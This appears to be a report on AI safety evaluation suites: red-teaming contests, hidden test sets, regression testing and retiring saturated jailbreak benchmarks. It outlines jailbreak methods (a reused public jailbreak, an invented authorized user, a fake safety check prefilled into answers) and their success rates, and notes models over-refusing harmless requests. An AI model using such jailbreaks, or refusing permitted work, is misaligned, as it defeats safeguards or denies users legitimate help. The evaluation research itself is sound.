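|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The scores are low but still separate the models. An attacker making 50 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of at least one success at Astra's chemical rate and a 95% chance at Neon's. The scores measure whether safeguards fail, not how much the answer would help someone build a weapon.

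Gray Swan's latest contest, held in the second half of November, shows how much more testing a crowd can do. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, so recruiting more people doesn't necessarily add more skilled attackers.

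### What secrecy protects and what it costs

A developer who can't see a test item can't write a rule against it or include it in training data. Keeping items secret therefore removes the easiest way to overfit, though a developer who tests many versions of a model can still learn something from the scores alone.

Keeping test items secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench counted harmless tool use as successful attacks, and Shaw found attacks that never reached the agent. Both needed access to the cases and the code to discover this. A private suite could contain the same mistakes for years, and a company with a bad score would have trouble proving that the test was wrong.

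Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs the test. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private red-teaming and safety training for AI developers, so the company may be testing its own customers' models. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, but readers can't tell from the scores whether the test items are equally fair to every model.

A private item also may not stay private once testers use it. To test a closed model, they usually have to send the item to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it. A company that trains on user conversations might collect test items this way without intending to cheat. Testers can avoid this problem with open models by running them on their own computers.

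### Auditors, delays and hidden test sets

One partial remedy is to give a trusted auditor access to the full data. Dziemian and colleagues gave theirs to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, which could look for duplicates or scoring errors without publishing the attacks. Both had also advised on the contest, so an auditor with no part in its design would be more independent.

Another option is to publish items after a delay. Organizers who hold a contest every quarter could release each old set once a new one is in use, so that outsiders could check past scores. During the delay, mistakes may influence decisions unnoticed. Delayed publication also helps only if the new attacks differ enough from the old ones that training on the old set doesn't amount to training on the new one.

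A third approach is to keep a hidden test set alongside a practice set. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, does this for chatbots. Version 1.0 of the benchmark has 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, split at random into official and practice sets of 12,000 each. Anyone can download 10% of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and holds more prompts in reserve to replace some of it. Its contracts forbid the companies that write the prompts from selling them to anyone else.

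Because the two large sets come from the same pool, a difference between their scores can reveal overfitting. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of practice prompts and 1.5% of official ones. With 12,000 independent prompts in each set, that gap is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Equal scores are less informative because the same three suppliers wrote both sets. A model trained on the practice prompts might learn the suppliers' style and improve on both, as with a random split of AdvBench.

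MLCommons also hides the language models that judge the answers, so that developers can't use them as filters. Its rules discourage changes that raise the score without making the system safer, and a developer who breaks the rules can face a permanent ban. Ghosh and colleagues also note that the benchmark could fail because prompts are sent to developers' servers. One safeguard they describe is confirming with the developer's engineers that the company won't record the prompts, but this still depends on trust.

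To earn the top grade, Excellent, a system must give unsafe answers to no more than 0.1% of prompts, or 12 in 12,000. No system earned it on version 1.0, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. The judge's errors may partly explain this, because its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer unsafe answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would flag about 120 of a perfectly safe system's 12,000 answers.

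Hidden prompts are also static. Version 1.0 includes users who know a few simple tricks, but not experts who adapt to the model. Ghosh and colleagues expect such experts to succeed substantially more often. MLCommons has since added a jailbreak test, and reports that none of 39 models did as well on it as on the ordinary safety test. In an early experiment for the project, the company PRISM Eval used a program that adapts prompts to the model under attack, which raised the prompts' success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

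## What are fixed suites still good for, and when should one be retired?

A fixed suite that can't distinguish between the best models can still show whether a new version has lost an old protection, and whether a developer has dealt with attacks that are already public. It also takes little work to run, because testers send the same probes each time and software does most of the scoring. Developers should stop using it as a main measure of robustness once the leading models' scores no longer differ meaningfully, but they usually have good reason to keep running it.

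### Regression testing

A *regression* is a fault in a new version that an earlier version didn't have. Software developers look for regressions by rerunning old tests after every change, and AI developers can do the same with attacks. They save the result of each probe, run the suite on the new version, and look for probes that used to fail and now succeed. Because a model's answers vary, they need to repeat those probes several times to see whether the change is real.

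Saturation makes regressions easier to detect. If the old version blocked all 1,000 probes, even one success against the new version stands out. A new version with a true attack success rate (ASR) of only 0.3% would very probably allow at least one, if the probes are independent. In a suite where 300 probes already succeeded, three more would look like noise.

Anthropic keeps a set of about 6,000 handwritten single-message prompts, both harmful and harmless. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it called the set nearly saturated but still useful for finding "clear regressions". Early in training, the model had refused too many of the harmless prompts. Anthropic traced the problem to prompts containing images and reduced it before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still includes single-message requests, alongside longer conversations and adaptive attacks.

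Someone has to read the answers before calling a lower score a regression. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 86.8% on requests for hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow, so the fault was in the test. The score for extremism also fell, from 100% to 92.5%. The published scores are consistent with a set of 53 conversations, in which case the drop is only four answers. With a set that small, two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time.

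An overall score can also hide a regression on one kind of attack. Franco's persuasive rewrites, for example, worked far more often on Claude Fable 5.1 than on the older Fable 5. Cisco proposes that developers publish the success rate of each kind of attack at every release, and hold back a model that gets worse on the most important kinds.

### Known attacks that still work

Some models still fail attacks that anyone can look up. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent 50 common jailbreak prompts to DeepSeek R1, and Fortune (2025) reported that all 50 worked.

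More than a year later, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested the company's newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request stated plainly. The researchers then tried three jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | ASR | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
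|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Invented user with special authorization | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The user's message and the system's standing instructions |
| Fake safety check at the start of the model's answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes | All of the above and the start of the answer |

The public jailbreak had circulated on social media, and it worked unchanged on the new model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model would have scored perfectly on a suite of plain requests, but adding this one stored attack would have exposed the weakness before release, without any adaptive search. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attack succeeded without ruining the answers.

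The timing matters more for DeepSeek than for most companies because people can download its models. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can add a filter when someone reports a jailbreak. But as Struppek and colleagues point out, a developer can't patch copies that other people already have, so a missed attack may keep working on them indefinitely.

This test covered one model, and the public jailbreak was written for that model's predecessor, so other companies' models might resist it without being much more robust. FAR.AI's later leaderboard is better evidence that known techniques can distinguish between developers' models. Combinations of mostly public techniques produced many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore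 treats resistance to such techniques as a minimum.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A current index can combine older tests with newer attacks. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models, introduced one covering 56 models in *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026). The index combines four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

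The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons of mass destruction and the sexual abuse of children, and leaves out subjects like political bias, where people disagree about the right answer. For each type of harm, it includes both harmful and harmless requests. The score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives more weight to the refusals.

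Artificial Analysis tests each model the way a motivated attacker could use it. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, where filters may block a request. It runs downloadable models on its own computers without separate safety filters, because an attacker could leave them out too. This realistically compares what attackers face, but it doesn't show which developer trained the more robust model.

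Combining tests also combines their scoring rules. On its FORTRESS leaderboard, Scale Labs gives a blocked harmful prompt a harm score of zero, but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A service that blocked every prompt would therefore get perfect scores for both safety and helpfulness. Measuring the share of harmless requests answered avoids this, provided blocked requests count as unanswered.

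Readers need the score for each part as well as the total. If two models score the same on four parts of a test and differ by 20 percentage points on the fifth, their simple averages differ by only four points. The total also doesn't show that four of the parts no longer distinguish them. The adversarial part will also become outdated. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions, and scores from those versions won't be comparable with launch scores.

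### Why scores from different suites can't be compared

Suppose a tester runs models A and B on an old suite, replaces the suite, and then runs B and C on the new one:

| Model | ASR, old suite | ASR, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | not tested |
| B | 0% | 30% |
| C | not tested | 18% |

B's ASR rose from 0% to 30% although nobody changed the model, so the new attacks are harder to block, at least for B. A's 12% on the old suite therefore doesn't show that A is more robust than C. C beat B and B beat A, but that doesn't show that C is better than A, because B may have learned to block the old attacks in particular. The tester has to run A on the new suite to find out. If A scores 50%, C is more robust against the new attacks, but if A scores 10%, A is the best of the three.

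Rankings do reverse in practice. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote a harder set of harmless requests by adding elaborate justifications and academic settings, and ran four models on both sets:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, old set | Harmless requests refused, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 6.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
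| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.04% |

Sonnet 4.5 scored best on the old set and worst on the harder one, because it tended to treat long explanations as a sign of deception. The old set also covers six other languages and questions about explosives, but these differences don't explain the reversal, because Sonnet still refused less often than Opus 4.6 on the old set's English prompts alone.

### Ways to connect an old suite to a new one

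The most reliable way to compare models after a suite changes is to rerun the old models on the new version. When Anthropic replaced a small part of its prompts for Claude Opus 4.1, it also tested Opus 4 on the updated set. Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses 98.76% of the time, and Opus 4 did so 97.27% of the time. Independent testers can do the same across companies. The dashboard described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* compares models using the center's own test results.

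Rerunning a suite on an old model costs money, and it becomes impossible once a company withdraws the model. The old model's score may also change. In April 2026, OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 97.9% on requests for help with violent crime. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it listed GPT-5.5 at 94.0% in the same category and GPT-5.6 Sol at 93.4%. Sol is 4.5 points below GPT-5.5's April score but only 0.6 below its July score. OpenAI warns that its rules, judges and datasets change, so only scores in the same table are comparable.

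Another method is to keep some items from the old suite in the new one. Testers can compare every model on those items, and use the results to estimate how much harder the new items are. A common statistical tool for this is the Rasch model, which gives each model a robustness $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $z$, and assumes that

$$\Pr(\text{safe answer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-z)}}.$$

If the shared items put both suites on one scale, the tester can estimate how an old model would do on items it was never tested on. But a model that answers every shared item safely has no finite estimate of $\theta$, because any higher value would fit its perfect score better. Saturation thus removes the information this method needs. A Stanford collection has results for 81 models on 400 requests from Mazeika and colleagues' HarmBench, which the collection marks as saturated. One of those models had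 the same result on every item.

The formula also assumes that all models find the same items hard. This assumption doesn't hold for the defenses that Le and colleagues tested, which ranked differently depending on the attack. The shared items are also the oldest in the new suite, so developers have had the most time to train on them.

Testers can at least label every score with the versions of the suite, judge and model. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-5.3 Instant by stating that its results were for the version it shipped on 26 February 2026. Readers can use these labels to see when two scores shouldn't be compared, but the labels can't correct for the differences between versions.

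Category names can mislead readers about whether a test has changed. In the GPT-5.6 results, OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" without changing the test, but also merged "harassment" into "hate". Three older models have scores in the merged category identical to their earlier scores for hate alone, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reran them on the merged set.

Developers can also report the old and new suites side by side for several releases. OpenAI does this with prompt injections hidden in connected services such as email, and with stronger versions of the attacks aimed at web search and other tools. GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of the original attacks and 69.7% of the stronger ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100% and 91.0%. The original test had almost no room to show the improvement seen on the stronger one. Part of that improvement may be specific to known attacks, since OpenAI's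 *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that the company's prompt-injection tests at that time came from the same data as its training.

Side-by-side reporting doubles the work and lets a company advertise whichever score looks better. It also helps only with models that the developer ran on both suites.

### How OpenAI replaced a saturated set

OpenAI's retirement of its saturated set of forbidden requests is well documented. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July of that year, the company announced that it would soon stop publishing results for the set and introduced a replacement made of longer conversations that resemble real use. It reported both sets for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and ran the older o3 on the new set. These are the shares of responses that the judge did not mark as unsafe in some roughly matching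 categories:

| Category | ChatGPT agent, old set | ChatGPT agent, new set | o3, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 100% | 82.6% | 73.9% |
| Violent crime | 100% | 93.3% | 83.8% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 100% | 85.4% | 77.9% |
| Personal data | 98.8% to 99.6% | 93.2% | 92.5% |

ChatGPT agent scored between 98.8% and 100% across all categories on the old set and between 80.3% and 98.9% on the new one. According to OpenAI, it was level with o3 on the old set. On the new set, it scored higher than o3 in all 11 categories, by 0.7 to 14.5 percentage points.

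The new set may exaggerate this improvement. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models had handled badly. If o3 was one of those models, OpenAI chose the questions partly based on its failures, and a new model with different weaknesses would score better than o3 even if it was no safer overall.

OpenAI again reported scores on both sets for GPT-5 in August 2025, and later reported only the new set. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had perfect scores in two of the new set's categories, nonviolent crime and extremism, so parts of it had started to saturate within eight months.

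In the same month, OpenAI replaced its test of known jailbreaks with one that uses conversations in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers. It also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new test for comparison. In July, OpenAI was still revising the test and called its results "directional rather than definitive". A replacement may therefore need to run alongside the old test for a while before anyone relies on its scores.

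### When and how to retire a suite

To decide whether to retire a suite, testers can start with the leading models' confidence intervals. If the intervals overlap and the scores are close to the limit, the suite probably can't rank those models. For a model with a score of zero, testers should calculate the interval with the rule of three instead of resampling, because resampling made Jailbreak Distillation's measure of separability unreliable near zero.

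A suite can stop being useful for ranking models even when their error margins don't overlap. On the harmful half of Anthropic's harder set, Opus 4.5 gave 99.28% harmless responses and Opus 4.6 gave 99.18%, each with a margin of 0.04 points. With 70,000 harmful prompts, this 0.1-point difference is statistically significant, but Anthropic examined the responses and found no meaningful difference in safety. Testers should decide in advance what difference would matter, such as one percentage point, and stop using the suite to rank models when the leaders are closer than that.

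Anthropic meant this half to be harder too and made the harmful intent less obvious, but the scores hardly changed from the original set's 99.69% and 99.64%. Testers should therefore check that a replacement distinguishes between models before they switch to it.

They should then try rewritten probes and attack families that the developer didn't use for training or tuning. If these succeed, the old suite's near-zero ASR is misleading, and the developer should immediately stop presenting it as evidence of general robustness. If they fail, the models may really have improved, but the suite still can't rank them. Evaluators can also check whether gains on a suite predict gains on tests that the developer kept separate. OpenAI used this check to choose between two tests of health advice, and found that the newer HealthBench Professional predicted other results much better than the original HealthBench.

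A suite can be saturated for the leading companies' models and still expose weaknesses in others, as the DeepSeek result shows, so testers should run it on a few weaker or recently released models before retiring it. If those models also block every attack, testers can run the suite on an undefended model to check whether the attacks and the judge still work.

After retirement, the suite becomes a regression test. The developer should remove near-duplicates to save money, then keep the remaining items, judge and settings fixed. It should investigate every attack that newly succeeds instead of publishing an average. The developer can add newly discovered jailbreaks in a separate, labeled section once it has blocked them. Keeping some items private makes the test harder to pass by training on the list.

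The developer should also record the final scores, the models tested, the replacement and why it retired the suite, because the reason determines what the suite is still good for. A saturated suite can catch regressions, but a suite with a faulty judge may report false regressions or miss real ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it dropped two image tests because other evaluations already covered the same harms. Yu and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks also state which risks they leave out, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed do so.

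A written reason for dropping a test matters most when the developer's new model did badly on it. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on two tests of whether a monitor can detect certain behavior from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI read samples of the results, concluded that much of the decline probably came from faulty grading, and dropped both tests until it could fix them. It published the poor scores and this explanation, and acknowledged that it couldn't fully rule out another cause for the decline on one test, so readers can judge the decision.
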